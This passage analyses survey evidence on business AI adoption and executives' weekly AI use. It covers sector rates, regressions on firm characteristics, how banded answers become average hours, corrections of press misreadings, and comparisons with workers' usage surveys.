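Most of the executive survey's evidence on which firms use AI comes from Britain. Yotzov and colleagues chose the Bank of England's Decision Maker Panel (DMP) for this analysis because it has more responses than the American panel and more information about each firm. The database of company accounts also gives directors' ages. The sample is the 2,793 firms used to calculate the 64% adoption rate, with each firm's latest answer from spring 2025 or the following winter.

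The US analysis covers only size and productivity, and larger and more productive firms were more likely to use AI there too. However, it measures productivity as sales per employee, while the British analysis uses value added (sales minus the cost of bought-in goods and services) per employee. A fuel wholesaler, for example, can have very high sales per employee but low value added per employee.

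The paper has no such breakdown for Germany or Australia.

### Adoption by sector

The sector figures come from the winter round of the DMP and are employment-weighted.

| UK sector | Firms using AI |
|---|---|
| Professional and scientific services | 87% |
| Finance and insurance | 86% |
| Information and communications | 83% |
| Transport and storage | 73% |
| Real estate | 72% |
| Wholesale and retail | 71% |
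| Administrative and support services | 70% |
| Manufacturing | 69% |
| Health | 66% |
| Recreational services | 66% |
| Other services | 66% |
| Construction | 63% |
| Other production (including farming, mining and energy) | 63% |
| Accommodation and food | 58% |

AI use in the top three sectors is at least ten percentage points higher than in any other sector. Much of the work in these three is writing, calculating and programming at a desk, the tasks current AI does best. Solicitors, for example, spend much of their time producing documents, while most hotel staff clean rooms, cook and serve.

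Even so, 58% of employees in accommodation and food work for a firm that uses some AI. Because even light use counts as adoption, the sectors probably differ more in how much they use AI than in whether they use it.

The order of sectors in the middle of the table means little. The survey has about 2,000 British responses across 14 sectors, or roughly 140 per sector on average, and a sample of that size has a margin of error of at least eight percentage points either way. Sampling error could easily explain the gap between transport and manufacturing, but the gap between professional services and hotels is far too wide for that.

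Real estate ranks differently in two surveys of British firms. Ingham (2026), in *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*, reports that it ranked second among industries in the government survey, with 45% of firms using AI compared with 32% of all businesses. For that survey, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), interviewers telephoned 3,503 businesses between January and April 2026. In the DMP, real estate ranks fifth and is only one point above the national rate. Real estate employs a small part of the British workforce, so neither survey is likely to include many property firms, and a few unusual answers could move it several places.

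### What the regressions do

Banks tend to be larger than restaurants and to pay better, so simply comparing the two sectors can't show whether AI use is related to sector, size or pay. Yotzov and colleagues therefore used regression, which finds the line or formula that best fits the data.

They gave each firm a score of 100 if it used any AI and 0 if it didn't. The average score of a group of firms is then the percentage that use AI. In the simplest version, they fitted a line relating this score to one characteristic, such as the number of employees:

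*Predicted % using AI = constant + 3.22 × ln(employees)*

"ln" is the natural logarithm, which rises by about 0.69 each time the number of employees doubles. The coefficient of 3.22 therefore means that a firm with twice as many employees is about 2.2 percentage points more likely to use AI (3.22 × 0.69). The predicted difference is the same between firms with 50 and 100 employees as between firms with 500 and 1,000.

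They then put the characteristics into one regression, along with the firm's industry and the date of its answer. The regression estimates how AI use differs with each characteristic between firms that are alike in all the others. Its industry groups are narrower than the 14 sectors above, so it compares hotels with other hotels rather than with restaurants. The date matters because British adoption rose by ten percentage points between the two rounds.

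The table translates the coefficients into percentage points.

| Difference between two firms | Looking at this factor alone | Comparing otherwise similar firms | Significance level, otherwise similar firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as many employees | +2.2 | +3.4 to +3.5 | 1% |
| 10% higher average pay | +1.2 | +0.6 to +0.7 | 5% |
| 10% higher productivity | +0.6 | +0.3 | 10% |
| Productivity growth ten points higher in 2025 | +2.2 | +2.4 | 5% |
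| Directors ten years older on average | −5.3 | −6.0 to −6.1 | 1% |
| Firm ten years older | −1.1 | +1.5 | 5% or 10% |

Some rows have a range because the researchers ran the full comparison twice, once with productivity growth and once with sales growth and employment growth in its place. They define productivity growth as sales growth minus employment growth, so the three can't all go into the same formula.

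The last column shows each result's statistical significance. If a characteristic had no relationship with AI use, a result significant at the 1% level would appear in fewer than one sample in a hundred, while a result significant only at the 10% level could appear in almost one in ten. A result at the 10% level is therefore weak evidence, especially in a table that tests about ten characteristics.

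### Size, pay, productivity and directors' age

A firm with 5,000 employees is about 15 percentage points more likely to use AI than one with 50, and 22 or 23 points more likely if the two are otherwise similar. The gap may widen because some of Britain's largest employers are in low-paying industries such as retail, where adoption is lower than in law or finance. Comparing firms in the same industry and at the same level of pay removes that effect.

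Other surveys also find more AI use at larger firms, including the official British figures that Coyle and colleagues break down by size. *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026), a study for the chambers of commerce association Eurochambres, found that small and medium-sized firms lagged behind larger ones in every European country it covered.

Part of this pattern arises because one use of AI is enough for a firm to count as a user, and a firm with 5,000 employees has far more chances to have one than a firm with 50. Large firms would be more likely to count even if their employees were no more likely to use AI than those at small firms, so the size result doesn't show that people at large firms use AI more.

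Pay still predicts AI use fairly reliably, but its coefficient falls by about half, from 12.72 to between 6.4 and 6.9. Much of the original relationship must reflect other differences between high-paying and low-paying firms, such as industry.

The coefficient on productivity also falls by about half, from 6.31 to just over 3, and the evidence becomes much weaker. The 95% range for the new estimate runs from slightly below zero to almost 7, so the data are compatible with no relationship. Yotzov and colleagues still list productivity among the "most robust predictors" of AI use, which is a generous description of a result that is significant only at the 10% level.

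A second set of regressions gives some support for a link between productivity and AI use. These regressions count the AI technologies each firm used instead of scoring AI use as yes or no, and productivity is statistically significant at the 5% level even after accounting for the other factors. Productivity also overlaps with pay, since productive firms can afford higher wages. When a regression includes both, it has trouble separating them, so a real relationship between productivity and AI use can look weak.

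The productivity chart covers 2,065 firms, so about a quarter of the sample has no productivity figure. Many of the missing firms are probably small, because British law lets small companies publish accounts without a profit and loss statement. The researchers kept these firms in the full regressions and added a marker for the missing figure, which preserves the sample size, but these firms add no information about productivity.

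Directors' age is one of the most consistent predictors of AI use. Firms whose directors average 65 are about 11 percentage points less likely to use AI than firms whose directors average 45. Among otherwise similar firms, the gap is about 12 points. Older directors may be slower to approve new software, but the regression can't show that this causes the gap. Firms with older directors may also have longer-serving staff or more customers who prefer the telephone, and the regression doesn't account for either.

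None of these characteristics is a good predictor of whether a particular firm uses AI. The coefficients and standard errors imply that, taken separately, size and productivity each account for about 1% of the variation in AI use between firms, and pay for about 2%. Many small, low-paying firms use AI, and many large, high-paying ones reported that they don't.

### Do younger firms use AI more?

The paper's abstract reports higher usage rates at "younger and more productive firms". In the first version, Yotzov and colleagues similarly wrote that AI was used by "particularly younger, more productive firms". Both versions have the same coefficients. The evidence on how adoption varies with firm age comes entirely from Britain.

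In a simple comparison without controls, younger firms were slightly more likely to use AI. Each additional year of age is associated with a 0.11-percentage-point lower likelihood of use, so a firm founded in 1975 is about 4.4 points less likely to use AI than one founded in 2015. This difference is statistically significant only at the 10% level.

In the full comparison, the coefficient on firm age changes from negative to positive (+0.15). Among firms with the same size, pay, productivity, industry and directors' age, older firms were slightly more likely to use AI.

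The flip is possible because old firms tend to differ from young ones in other ways, probably most importantly in having older directors. If two firms are alike except that one is 40 years older, the full regression predicts that the older firm is 6 percentage points more likely to use AI (40 × 0.15). If its directors are also ten years older, its predicted likelihood falls by about 6 points, which makes the two firms about equally likely to use AI. If the gap between the directors is wider than that, the older firm is predicted to be less likely to use AI.

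Young firms do use AI more, as the abstract states, but nothing in the survey suggests that their youth is the reason. A company selling AI software to British businesses may only need to know that new firms are slightly more likely to use AI. The full comparison is more useful to the owner of a 60-year-old engineering firm who wonders whether its age is a handicap, and it suggests that it isn't.

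The safest reading is that the advantage of young firms disappears once the other factors are included. The results are too weak to conclude that being old makes firms adopt AI. The positive coefficient for firm age is small and only just significant at the 5% level in one version and the 10% level in the other. In the regressions on the number of technologies, the coefficient goes from slightly negative to zero and never turns positive. Yotzov and colleagues leave firm age off their list of robust predictors, but they don't mention that its coefficient changed sign.

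The age gap may be much larger in poorer countries. A survey described in *AI Begins to Take Root in Emerging Market Firms* (African Business, 2026) found that about 10% of firms founded before 2000 used AI, compared with more than half of those founded after 2015. The British line predicts a gap of only two or three percentage points for a similar difference in age. The magazine attributes the pattern to start-ups designed around AI from the beginning. But these figures are also raw, and the founders of those start-ups may well be younger than the people running the older firms.

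### Does AI make firms more productive?

The link between productivity and AI use doesn't show that AI makes firms more productive, because there are at least two other explanations. Productive firms may adopt AI first because they have money to spend and staff who can make new software work. Or something else, such as good management, may make a firm both more productive and quicker to try AI. The regressions can't control for management quality because the accounts don't record it.

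AI users are roughly 20% more productive than non-users by the estimate below, and the size of that gap suggests that AI explains little of it. Yotzov and colleagues don't publish the average difference, but their results allow an estimate. The coefficient of 6.31, its standard error of 1.26 and the 2,065 firms together imply that log productivity has a standard deviation of about 0.84. The gap in log productivity is then about 0.0631 × 0.84² ÷ (0.64 × 0.36), or 0.19, which is equivalent to roughly 20%.

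British executives estimated that AI had raised productivity by an average of 0.29% over the previous three years. Even if the whole gain went to the 64% of firms that used AI, it would average less than half a percent per firm. If these estimates are roughly right, nearly all of the 20% gap has some other cause.

They could be underestimating. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), a review of research on AI in organisations, lists a study of EU and US firms that found adopting AI raises labour productivity by about 4%, mostly in large firms. That gain would be substantial, but it would explain only about a fifth of the gap.

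There is also direct evidence that productive firms adopt AI first. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) uses financial data from before the purchase to examine which publicly traded companies bought ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for organisations. Companies with higher revenue per employee were more likely to buy it later, even compared with companies of similar size in the same industry. ChatGPT Enterprise can't have caused the higher revenue, because the revenue came before the purchase. The researchers still warn against reading the result as causal, since they can't tell whether high revenue leads to adoption or whether both have a common cause.

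*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about large American companies in a different way. Companies that use more AI have a higher stock market value relative to their assets. That relationship is much weaker when the researchers compare each company with itself over time, which they take as a sign that highly valued companies are more likely to adopt AI. They think larger companies are probably also more likely to adopt it, because they can spread the fixed costs over more revenue.

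British firms whose productivity grew ten points faster in 2025 were about two points more likely to use AI. Although this result concerns growth and not just a firm's starting position, it doesn't establish that AI raised productivity, because the survey had no question about when firms started using it. AI may have helped some of them grow, while others may have had a good year and spent part of the proceeds on AI.

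An experiment could separate these explanations by giving AI tools to a random half of a group of firms and comparing the two halves later. The executive survey can't do that, but its repeat rounds could help. If firms that adopted AI between two rounds later became more productive than similar firms that didn't, that would strengthen the case that AI raises productivity. It wouldn't be conclusive, because firms may choose to invest in AI when they already expect to grow.

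## Executives' own use: about 1.5 hours a week

Yotzov and colleagues also asked the executives how often they themselves used AI in a normal working week, because the adoption rate doesn't show how much anyone uses it. The executives chose one of four answers.

| Answer | Share of respondents | Hours the researchers assigned | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 28% | 0 | 0 |
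| Up to 1 hour a week | 41% | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| 1 to 5 hours a week | 24% | 3 | 0.72 |
| More than 5 hours a week | 7% | 7.5 | 0.53 |
| **All respondents** | **100%** | | **1.45** |

In a typical week, 72% of executives used AI, most of them for an hour or less. The median executive used it for about half an hour.

Yotzov and colleagues treat these answers as a rough sign of how far AI has spread in the firm, since executives can tell their staff to use it. A finance director's hours may not represent those of other employees, though, and the question also has some weaknesses as a measure of executives' own use.

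Respondents had to decide what counts as AI use. If software transcribes a two-hour board meeting, an executive might count the two hours, the five minutes it takes to read the summary, or nothing. Time is also a poor measure of work that an executive hands over completely. A finance director who spends five minutes telling an AI agent to check a month of invoices has used AI for five minutes, even if the agent then works for an hour. The question covers a working week but doesn't limit use to work tasks, so an executive could also count a chatbot's help with a holiday booking at lunchtime.

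Few people know how many minutes a week they use a chatbot. The wide bands help because someone who can't remember whether they used one for two hours or three can still pick the right answer.

### How four answers become 1.5 hours

Nobody in the survey reported a number of hours. The researchers gave each answer a value, multiplied it by the share of executives who chose it and added up the results:

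*(0.28 × 0) + (0.41 × 0.5) + (0.24 × 3) + (0.07 × 7.5) = 1.45 hours*

The values 0.5 and 3 are the midpoints of their bands. The "more than 5 hours" band has no upper limit, so 7.5 is a guess. It would be right if, for example, those executives were spread evenly between 5 and 10 hours.

The guess matters because a few heavy users account for a lot of the total. By the researchers' values, the 7% in the top band supply 36% of all the hours. The 41% in the "up to 1 hour" band supply only 14%. Other values give quite different averages:

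| Assumption | Average hours a week |
|---|---|
| Everyone is at the bottom of their band (0, 0, 1 and 5 hours) | 0.6 |
| The "1 to 5 hours" group averages 2 hours | 1.2 |
| The researchers' values | 1.45 |
| The top group averages 10 hours | 1.6 |
| The top group averages 15 hours | 2.0 |

If the executives picked the right bands, the true average can't be lower than 0.6 hours a week. It has no firm upper limit, and each extra hour in the top group's average adds about four minutes to the overall average.

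The most likely errors are in opposite directions. Light use is much more common than heavy use, so people in the "1 to 5 hours" band are probably closer to 1 than to 5, which makes 3 a little too high. In the top band, a few people who keep a chatbot open all day would make 7.5 too low. With 2.5 hours for the middle band and 10 for the top one, the average is again 1.5. "Between one and two hours" is a fair description of what the survey found.

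Sampling error is tiny by comparison. With nearly 6,000 responses, it would be about three minutes either way if every executive counted equally.

The 1.5-hour average includes the 28% of executives who don't use AI. Those who do use it average about 2 hours (1.45 ÷ 0.72). In the abstract of the first version, Yotzov and colleagues wrote that over two thirds of top executives regularly use AI and that "their average use is only 1.5 hours a week", which sounds like an average for users alone. The March revision has the same ambiguity.

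### Small differences between countries

American executives averaged 1.7 hours of AI use a week, slightly less than the 1.8 hours that US workers reported in a separate survey. Australian executives averaged 1.5 hours, and British and German ones 1.4. The average across the four countries is 1.46 hours when weighted by number of responses. Weighting by workforce raises it to 1.6, because the United States then has by far the largest weight.

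Executives' weekly use differs by at most 18 minutes between countries, and the countries rank differently on hours than on adoption. Australia had the lowest adoption rate, 59%, but the second-highest hours. That second place is uncertain because Australia's margin of error, about ten minutes either way, is larger than its lead over Britain and Germany. American executives probably do use AI for the most hours, although part of their lead may come from which executives answered the survey.

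Because the results are weighted by employment, the habits of a finance director at a firm of 2,000 people count 20 times as much as those of one at a firm of 100. This weighting suits questions about firms better than questions about how an individual spends the week.

### How others have misread the figures

Among executives, 28% don't use AI and 41% use it for up to an hour, so 69% use it little or not at all. The share of firms that use AI is also 69%, but this is a coincidence.

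Charter, a publication about the future of work, reported on a talk by Nicholas Bloom, one of the researchers. According to its article, 69% of senior executives use AI for less than an hour a week "and 28% aren't using it at all". Both figures are essentially correct, but the 69% includes the 28%, along with any executives who use AI for exactly an hour. The share who use it for longer is therefore 31%, not the 3% a reader would get by treating the two groups as separate.

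The share of executives who don't use AI was 28% across the four countries and 25% in the British panel. In their first abstract, Yotzov and colleagues loosely rounded the four-country figure to "one quarter". They dropped the phrase in March, but early news articles still have it.

Two of those articles also contain plainer mistakes. According to Tom's Hardware's *Over 80% of companies report no productivity gains from AI so far*, a third of business leaders use AI. The correct figure is 72%. The article also contradicts itself by putting the share who don't use AI at a quarter, which leaves about 40% of executives unaccounted for. The writer most likely misread "over two thirds".

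ITPro's *CEOs aren't seeing any AI productivity gains* wrongly treats the 1.5-hour average as a maximum, stating that two-thirds of top executives use AI "for 1.5 hours a week at most". None of the survey's four answer options ended at 1.5 hours. The 7% of executives in the top band used AI for more than 1.5 hours, as did many of the 24% in the band below, so the total share above 1.5 hours was between 7% and 31%. The 69% who used AI for an hour or less don't support the article's claim, because they include executives who didn't use it at all, whom the article counts separately.

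The NBER summary for general readers correctly reports that over two-thirds of executives use AI in a typical week, and that average use is about 1.5 hours.

### Chief executives and finance directors

The average depends heavily on which executives it covers. Yotzov and colleagues split the British answers by job title. The last column below estimates the average for each title by applying their value for each usage band to the share of answers in that band.

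| UK respondents | Not at all | Up to 1 hour | 1 to 5 hours | More than 5 hours | Implied average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives | 24% | 34% | 27% | 15% | 2.1 hours |
| Finance directors | 24% | 50% | 23% | 3% | 1.2 hours |
| Other senior executives | 26% | 38% | 25% | 12% | 1.8 hours |

Chief executives and finance directors were equally likely to use AI, but about one in seven chief executives used it for more than five hours a week, while hardly any finance directors did. Half of the finance directors used it for up to an hour a week.

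This gap doesn't depend on the researchers' guess of 7.5 hours for the top band. If people in that band averaged 15 hours, chief executives would average 3.2 hours and finance directors 1.4. If everyone were at the bottom of their band, the averages would be 1.0 and 0.4. The gap is also unlikely to be due to chance, because it is almost an hour. The British panel probably had fewer than 300 chief executives in the winter round, which gives a margin of error of roughly 20 minutes either way, before the employment weights widen it.

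The survey has no question about what executives use AI for, so we can only guess at the reason. A chief executive spends a lot of time on speeches, messages to staff and strategy papers, which a chatbot can draft. A finance director works more with accounts, where a wrong figure can be expensive. Some chief executives may also overstate their use because they have told everyone else in the firm to use AI more.

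The job titles explain most of the British average. Finance directors make up about 64% of the panel, chief executives 14%, and people in other posts 22%. Multiplying each share by that group's average gives 0.75 hours from finance directors, 0.29 from chief executives and 0.40 from the rest. The total is 1.44 hours, which matches the published 1.4. (The match is approximate, because the job shares are long-run averages and give each respondent equal weight.)

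So the British figure mostly reflects finance directors' use. A panel of only chief executives would have averaged 2.1 hours, about 50% more. An equal mix of the three groups would have averaged 1.7 hours, the same as the American average.

That last result suggests that part of the American lead comes from the mix of jobs. About 30% of US respondents hold no senior post, compared with 7% in Britain. If the British panel had 23 percentage points fewer finance directors and 23 points more people who use AI for 1.8 hours a week, its average would rise by 0.16 hours, about half of the gap between the two countries. This is only a rough guide, since American middle managers may not behave like British senior executives. Yotzov and colleagues do report that chief executives used AI more than other respondents in the United States too.

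### Directors' age, firm size and pay

The researchers also ran regressions on British executives' hours of AI use in a sample of 2,642 firms, with the same method and firm characteristics as for adoption. The table shows their coefficients converted into minutes a week.

| Difference between two firms | Looking at this factor alone | Comparing otherwise similar firms |
|---|---|---|
| Directors ten years older on average | about −24 minutes | about −18 minutes |
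| Firm ten years older | about −10 minutes | no difference |
| Twice as many employees | about −4 minutes | no difference |
| Twice the average pay | about +9 minutes | about +8 minutes, not statistically significant |

Directors' age has the strongest link with executives' hours of AI use, and was also one of the strongest predictors of adoption. At firms whose directors average 65 years old, the executive who responded used AI about 50 minutes a week less than at firms where they average 45. Among otherwise similar firms, the gap is a little over half an hour, which is still large compared with the average of 1.4 hours a week.

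The age used here is the average for the whole board, not the respondent's own age. Older boards probably tend to have older finance directors, in which case the result partly reflects how people of different ages use AI. But a 40-year-old finance director might use AI less because the rest of the board has no interest in it. The regression can't separate these explanations.

Larger firms are more likely to use AI, but their executives use it less. Executives at firms with 5,000 employees use AI for nearly half an hour a week less than those at firms with 50. Perhaps finance directors at small firms write the reports that assistants or analysts would write at large ones. The gap disappears in the full comparison, however, so it may instead come from another difference between large and small firms, such as their industry or the age of their directors.

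Executives at large firms use AI slightly less, so weighting by employment lowers the average hours, although it raises the adoption rate. The effect on hours seems small. The regression sample, in which each executive appears to count once, averages 1.4 hours, but it includes some executives who last answered in early 2025, when use was much lower. If about 2,000 executives in the sample answered in the winter round, the unweighted winter average would be about 1.5 hours, compared with 1.4 after weighting.

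Yotzov and colleagues write in their introduction that usage is higher at better-paying firms. A simple comparison supports this. Among otherwise similar firms, the estimate is almost as large but much less precise, so the data are also compatible with no relationship.

### From 0.9 to 1.4 hours in Britain

The Bank of England had asked the same question in February and March 2025, so British executives' hours can be compared over nine or ten months.

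| UK respondents | February–March 2025 | November 2025–January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 45% | 25% |
| Up to 1 hour a week | 36% | 45% |
| 1 to 5 hours a week | 15% | 23% |
| More than 5 hours a week | 4% | 6% |
| Average, all respondents | 0.9 hours | 1.4 hours |
| Average, users only | 1.7 hours | 1.8 hours |

The overall average rose by about 50%, but the average among users hardly changed. Most of the growth came from executives who hadn't used AI before. If the average among users had stayed at 1.7 hours and only the number of users had grown, the overall average would have risen to almost 1.3 hours. That increase would be more than three quarters of the actual rise.

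Existing users may have increased their hours more than the last row suggests. New users probably start with a few short tasks, which lowers the average. The bands also don't capture some growth, because an executive who went from 1.5 hours to 4.5, or from 6 to 20, stayed in the same band.

A change in the mix of job titles among respondents can't explain the 20-point fall in the share of executives who don't use AI. In the winter round, that share was nearly the same for chief executives, finance directors and others. Some executives may have become more willing to call something AI, as may have happened with the adoption question, but that seems less likely here because people usually know whether they have opened a chatbot.

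British executives' own use of AI grew faster than their firms' use. In early 2025, 55% of respondents used AI themselves and 61% reported that their firm used it. By the winter, 75% used it themselves and 71% reported that their firm did.

### 2.1 hours in summer 2026

In the summer 2026 wave, 80% of executives regularly used AI, and average use was 2.1 hours a week, about 45% more than in the winter wave roughly seven months earlier. As with adoption, the comparison is inexact because the summer wave added Canada, Mexico and South Africa.

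The new countries probably don't account for the whole rise. If they supplied a third of the responses, their executives would have had to average 3.4 hours, twice the American average of the previous winter, for the original four countries to have stayed at 1.45. A different mix of jobs wouldn't be enough either. Even if every respondent in the new countries had been a chief executive who used AI as much as British chief executives did that winter, the overall average would have risen only to about 1.7 hours.

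It is harder to tell how much of the rise took place in the original four countries. If executives there had added hours at the same pace as British executives did in 2025, they would have reached about 1.8 hours a week by the summer. The new countries would then have had to average about 2.7 hours to bring the total to 2.1. That average is high but not implausible for three new panels, especially if many of the respondents were chief executives. The summer figure is therefore good evidence that executives were using AI more, but it only weakly supports the idea that growth had sped up.

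The growth looks different from Britain's in 2025, when more than three quarters of the rise came from new users. If the 2.1 hours again include people who don't use AI, the average among users rose from 2.0 hours in the winter to 2.6 in the summer. Had it stayed at 2.0, the increase in users from 72% to 80% would have lifted the overall average only to 1.6 hours, so about three quarters of the rise came from heavier use. One would expect this change as the number of executives who have never tried AI shrinks, but the new countries could have produced some of it if their executives are unusually heavy users.

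If the researchers kept the same four answers and values, an average of 2.1 hours requires many more people in the upper bands. If the share in the "1 to 5 hours" band had stayed at 24%, the share above 5 hours would have had to grow from 7% to about 16%. If the share above 5 hours had stayed at 7%, the "1 to 5 hours" share would have had to double to about 48%. The actual shares probably fell between these two cases.

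The more executives there are in the top band, the more the average depends on the guess of 7.5 hours. In the winter, if that guess was an hour too low, the average was four minutes too low. With 16% of executives in the top band, the same error would make the average more than nine minutes too low. Splitting "more than 5 hours" into two or three bands would fix most of this problem.

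## How executives' hours compare with workers' hours

Yotzov and colleagues also surveyed workers to see how their AI use compared with the executives' average of 1.5 hours a week. In December 2025, about 3,000 people answered their AI questions in the Survey of Working Arrangements and Attitudes, a monthly survey of US residents aged 20 to 64. They used generative AI for their jobs for an average of 1.8 hours a week. About 2,000 British employees answered the same question that month and averaged about two hours.

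Yotzov and colleagues conclude that employees use AI for about as long as executives do. This describes the United States fairly well. Executives there averaged 1.7 hours, and the six-minute gap between them and employees is smaller than the margin of error for the executives' average alone, which is roughly seven minutes either way.

It fits Britain less well. British executives averaged 1.4 hours, so British workers used AI for about 40% longer. The paper gives the British workers' figure in a footnote, which compares it with the American workers' figure but not with the British executives'. Job titles may explain the gap, since most of the British executives are finance directors, who averaged about 1.2 hours. British chief executives averaged about 2.1 hours, close to the British workers' average.

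### Two different questions

Executives and workers didn't answer the same question about their hours.

| | Executives | US workers |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Any AI | Generative AI |
| Period | A typical working week | Last week |
| Purpose | Any | Their job |
| Answer | One of four weekly bands | Average time spent "actively using" it on the days they used it |
| Weights | Firm's employment (except in Australia) | Age, sex, education and earnings |

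The first and third rows make the executives' question broader, which should raise their average a little. The second row probably does the same, because workers who hadn't used generative AI in the previous week counted as zero even if they normally used it. According to the Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), 30% of Americans who use AI at work hadn't used it in the past week. But the effect on average hours is small. If these people made up 13% of all workers and were each counted as using it for half an hour, the workers' average would rise by only four minutes.

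How heavy users' hours are counted probably matters more. An executive who uses AI for four hours every working day ticks "more than 5 hours a week", which is counted as 7.5 hours. A worker who does the same reports four hours a day, which comes to 20 hours over five days.

Executives also tend to work longer weeks. If executives work 50 hours a week and workers work 40, American executives spend 3.4% of their working week using AI and workers spend 4.5%.

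### A second measure of workers' hours

The Real-Time Population Survey (RPS), a national online survey of US adults aged 18 to 64, provides a check on the 1.8 hours. It has tracked generative AI use since August 2024. About 5,000 people answer each quarterly round (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026, *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*). Allen's figure that 41% of individuals use generative AI for work comes from this survey.

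Nordqvist (2026), in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*, reports that the share of employed respondents who used it at work rose from 40.7% in November 2025 to 45.2% in May 2026. In May, workers spent 6.3% of all work hours using generative AI, counting the hours of people who never used it. That averages about 2.5 hours per worker in a 40-hour week.

The St. Louis Fed's *Generative AI, Productivity and the Future of Work* also assumes a 40-hour week when it converts shares into hours. The true average week is probably somewhat shorter because many people work part-time. A 36-hour week would give 2.3 hours.

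The American executives answered in November 2025, six months before the May 2026 figures. If users spent the same share of their time on AI in both months, AI took up about 5.7% of all work hours in November (6.3 × 40.7 ÷ 45.2), or 2.3 hours a week.

| Group | Date | Average hours a week, including non-users |
|---|---|---|
| US executives | November 2025 | 1.7 |
| US workers, RPS | November 2025 | about 2.3 (estimate) |
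| US workers, Yotzov and colleagues | December 2025 | 1.8 |
| UK executives | November 2025 to January 2026 | 1.4 |
| UK workers | December 2025 | about 2 |
| US workers, RPS | May 2026 | 2.5 |
| US workers, RPS | August 2026 | 2.1 |
| Executives in seven countries | Summer 2026 | 2.1 |

The August figure comes from Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which publishes the survey's results. That month, 40.5% of employed respondents used generative AI for work, and it took up 5.3% of work hours. Both figures were lower than in May, and the share of users was back at its November level.

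Each round has around 3,500 employed respondents, so chance alone would rarely produce a fall of almost five points. The season might have played a part. Bick, Blandin and Deming show in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* that the share of work hours saved with AI also dipped in the summer of 2025, but only from 1.81% to 1.75%, before rising to 2.0% in the autumn. One low round doesn't establish that workers were giving up on AI, though it is a good reason not to rely too much on the May figure.

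### How the RPS calculates hours

The RPS estimates run higher than the executives' averages partly because of how Bick, Blandin and Deming score the answers, a method they describe in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*. People who used generative AI for their job last week say whether they used it on one workday, more than one or every workday. They also choose one of four bands for their active use on each of those days: under 15 minutes, between 15 minutes and an hour, between one and four hours, or over four hours. The researchers work out the lowest and highest weekly totals that fit both answers and take the midpoint.

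Suppose a payroll clerk works five days a week and used a chatbot on more than one of them but not all, for between 15 minutes and an hour each day. The clerk's total could be anywhere from half an hour (two days of 15 minutes) to four hours (four days of an hour). It is counted as 2.25 hours, which could be far from the true figure.

The midpoint gives especially high totals to the heaviest users. A programmer who uses AI for more than four hours every day could have a total of 20 to 40 hours, which is counted as 30. An executive with the same habits is counted as 7.5. For every 1% of workers who use AI as much as the programmer, this difference in scoring adds about 13 minutes to the workers' average. Fewer than 3% of workers could therefore account for the whole gap between the workers' 2.3 hours and the American executives' 1.7.

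Across the surveys, executives and workers both used AI for roughly one and a half to two and a half hours a week. Executives don't stand out as unusually light users, and the RPS doesn't show that workers used AI more than their bosses did.

### More users among executives, fewer hours each

Executives and workers average similar hours of AI use, but a larger share of executives use it, and each user spends less time on it. About 72% of executives used AI in a typical week, while 45% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs in May 2026. Dividing hours by users gives about 2 hours a week for an executive who uses AI and 5.6 for a worker who does.

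The real gap is probably much smaller than that, because the scoring inflates the workers' figure and a rough estimate shows similar shares of heavy users in both groups. In the Census Bureau's survey, 24% of people who use AI at work had used it every day in the past week. The St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* reports that 52% of RPS respondents who used generative AI every workday in late 2024 spent an hour or more a day on it. Multiplying the two percentages suggests that about 12% of workers who use AI do so daily for a total of at least five hours a week. Among executives who use AI, about 10% spend more than five hours a week on it (7 ÷ 72). The calculation for workers combines two surveys from different years and leaves out people who use AI heavily on only some days, so it is only a plausibility check.

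The rise in total hours of AI use came mainly from new users, both among workers and among British executives during 2025. Bick and colleagues find that people who use generative AI for work have spent about the same number of hours a week on it since November 2024. *Does generative AI save time at work?*, a post on the St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog, instead concludes that existing users are relying on AI more heavily, but its figures imply only a modest increase. Between 2024 and spring 2026, the share of workers who had used AI in the past week rose from 28.2% to 39.2%, and the share of work hours spent using AI rose from 4.1% to 6.3%. Weekly users therefore spent about 15% of their work time using AI at the start and 16% at the end.

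### Many occupations, but often a minority of workers

An average of about two hours also doesn't show the large differences between jobs. To measure them, Bick and colleagues asked respondents for their occupation and showed them the ten most important tasks for that occupation in O\*NET, a US government database of jobs. Respondents ticked the tasks they did, 4.7 on average, and then the ones for which they regularly used generative AI. The researchers pooled four survey rounds from August 2025 to May 2026, with almost 14,000 employed respondents.

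Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) describes use of the technology as "widespread but shallow". In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used generative AI. But at least half used it in only 40% of occupations and for fewer than 3% of tasks. The highest rate for any task was 61%, for reading documents to gather technical information.

Chief executives were among the ten occupations with the highest AI use in the RPS, at 79.7%, slightly ahead of software developers at 78.8%. In the executive survey, a similar share of British chief executives, 76%, said they used AI. The RPS pays its respondents a few dollars, which could again attract impostors, but nobody had to pose as a chief executive to take part. A more likely difference between the two groups is that some chief executives in the RPS run very small companies, which the British panel excludes.

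At the low end, 7.6% of receptionists and 11.3% of cleaners in homes and hotels used generative AI at work. Hours of use vary as much. In computing and mathematical occupations, workers used AI for 15.1% of their work hours in spring 2026. That is about six hours in a 40-hour week, five times the average for British finance directors.

Bick and colleagues find that AI use also varies widely among people doing the same work, so a finance director's hours may be a poor guide even to those of the accounts department. The task explains about 11% of the variation in whether workers use AI for it, and adding age, sex, race and education raises this only to 13%. Adding the identity of the worker raises it to 44%, so some people use AI across much of their job while others doing the same tasks rarely use it. Part of this difference could come from the employer, since the survey can't separate a worker's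 own habits from the firm's rules and software.

### What hours leave out

Hours measure the time people spend using AI, which can be a poor guide to how much work AI does. A lawyer who gets a usable summary of a contract in 30 seconds adds half a minute to the total, even if writing the summary without AI would have taken an hour. A faster model could reduce the lawyer's hours of use while doing more of the work.

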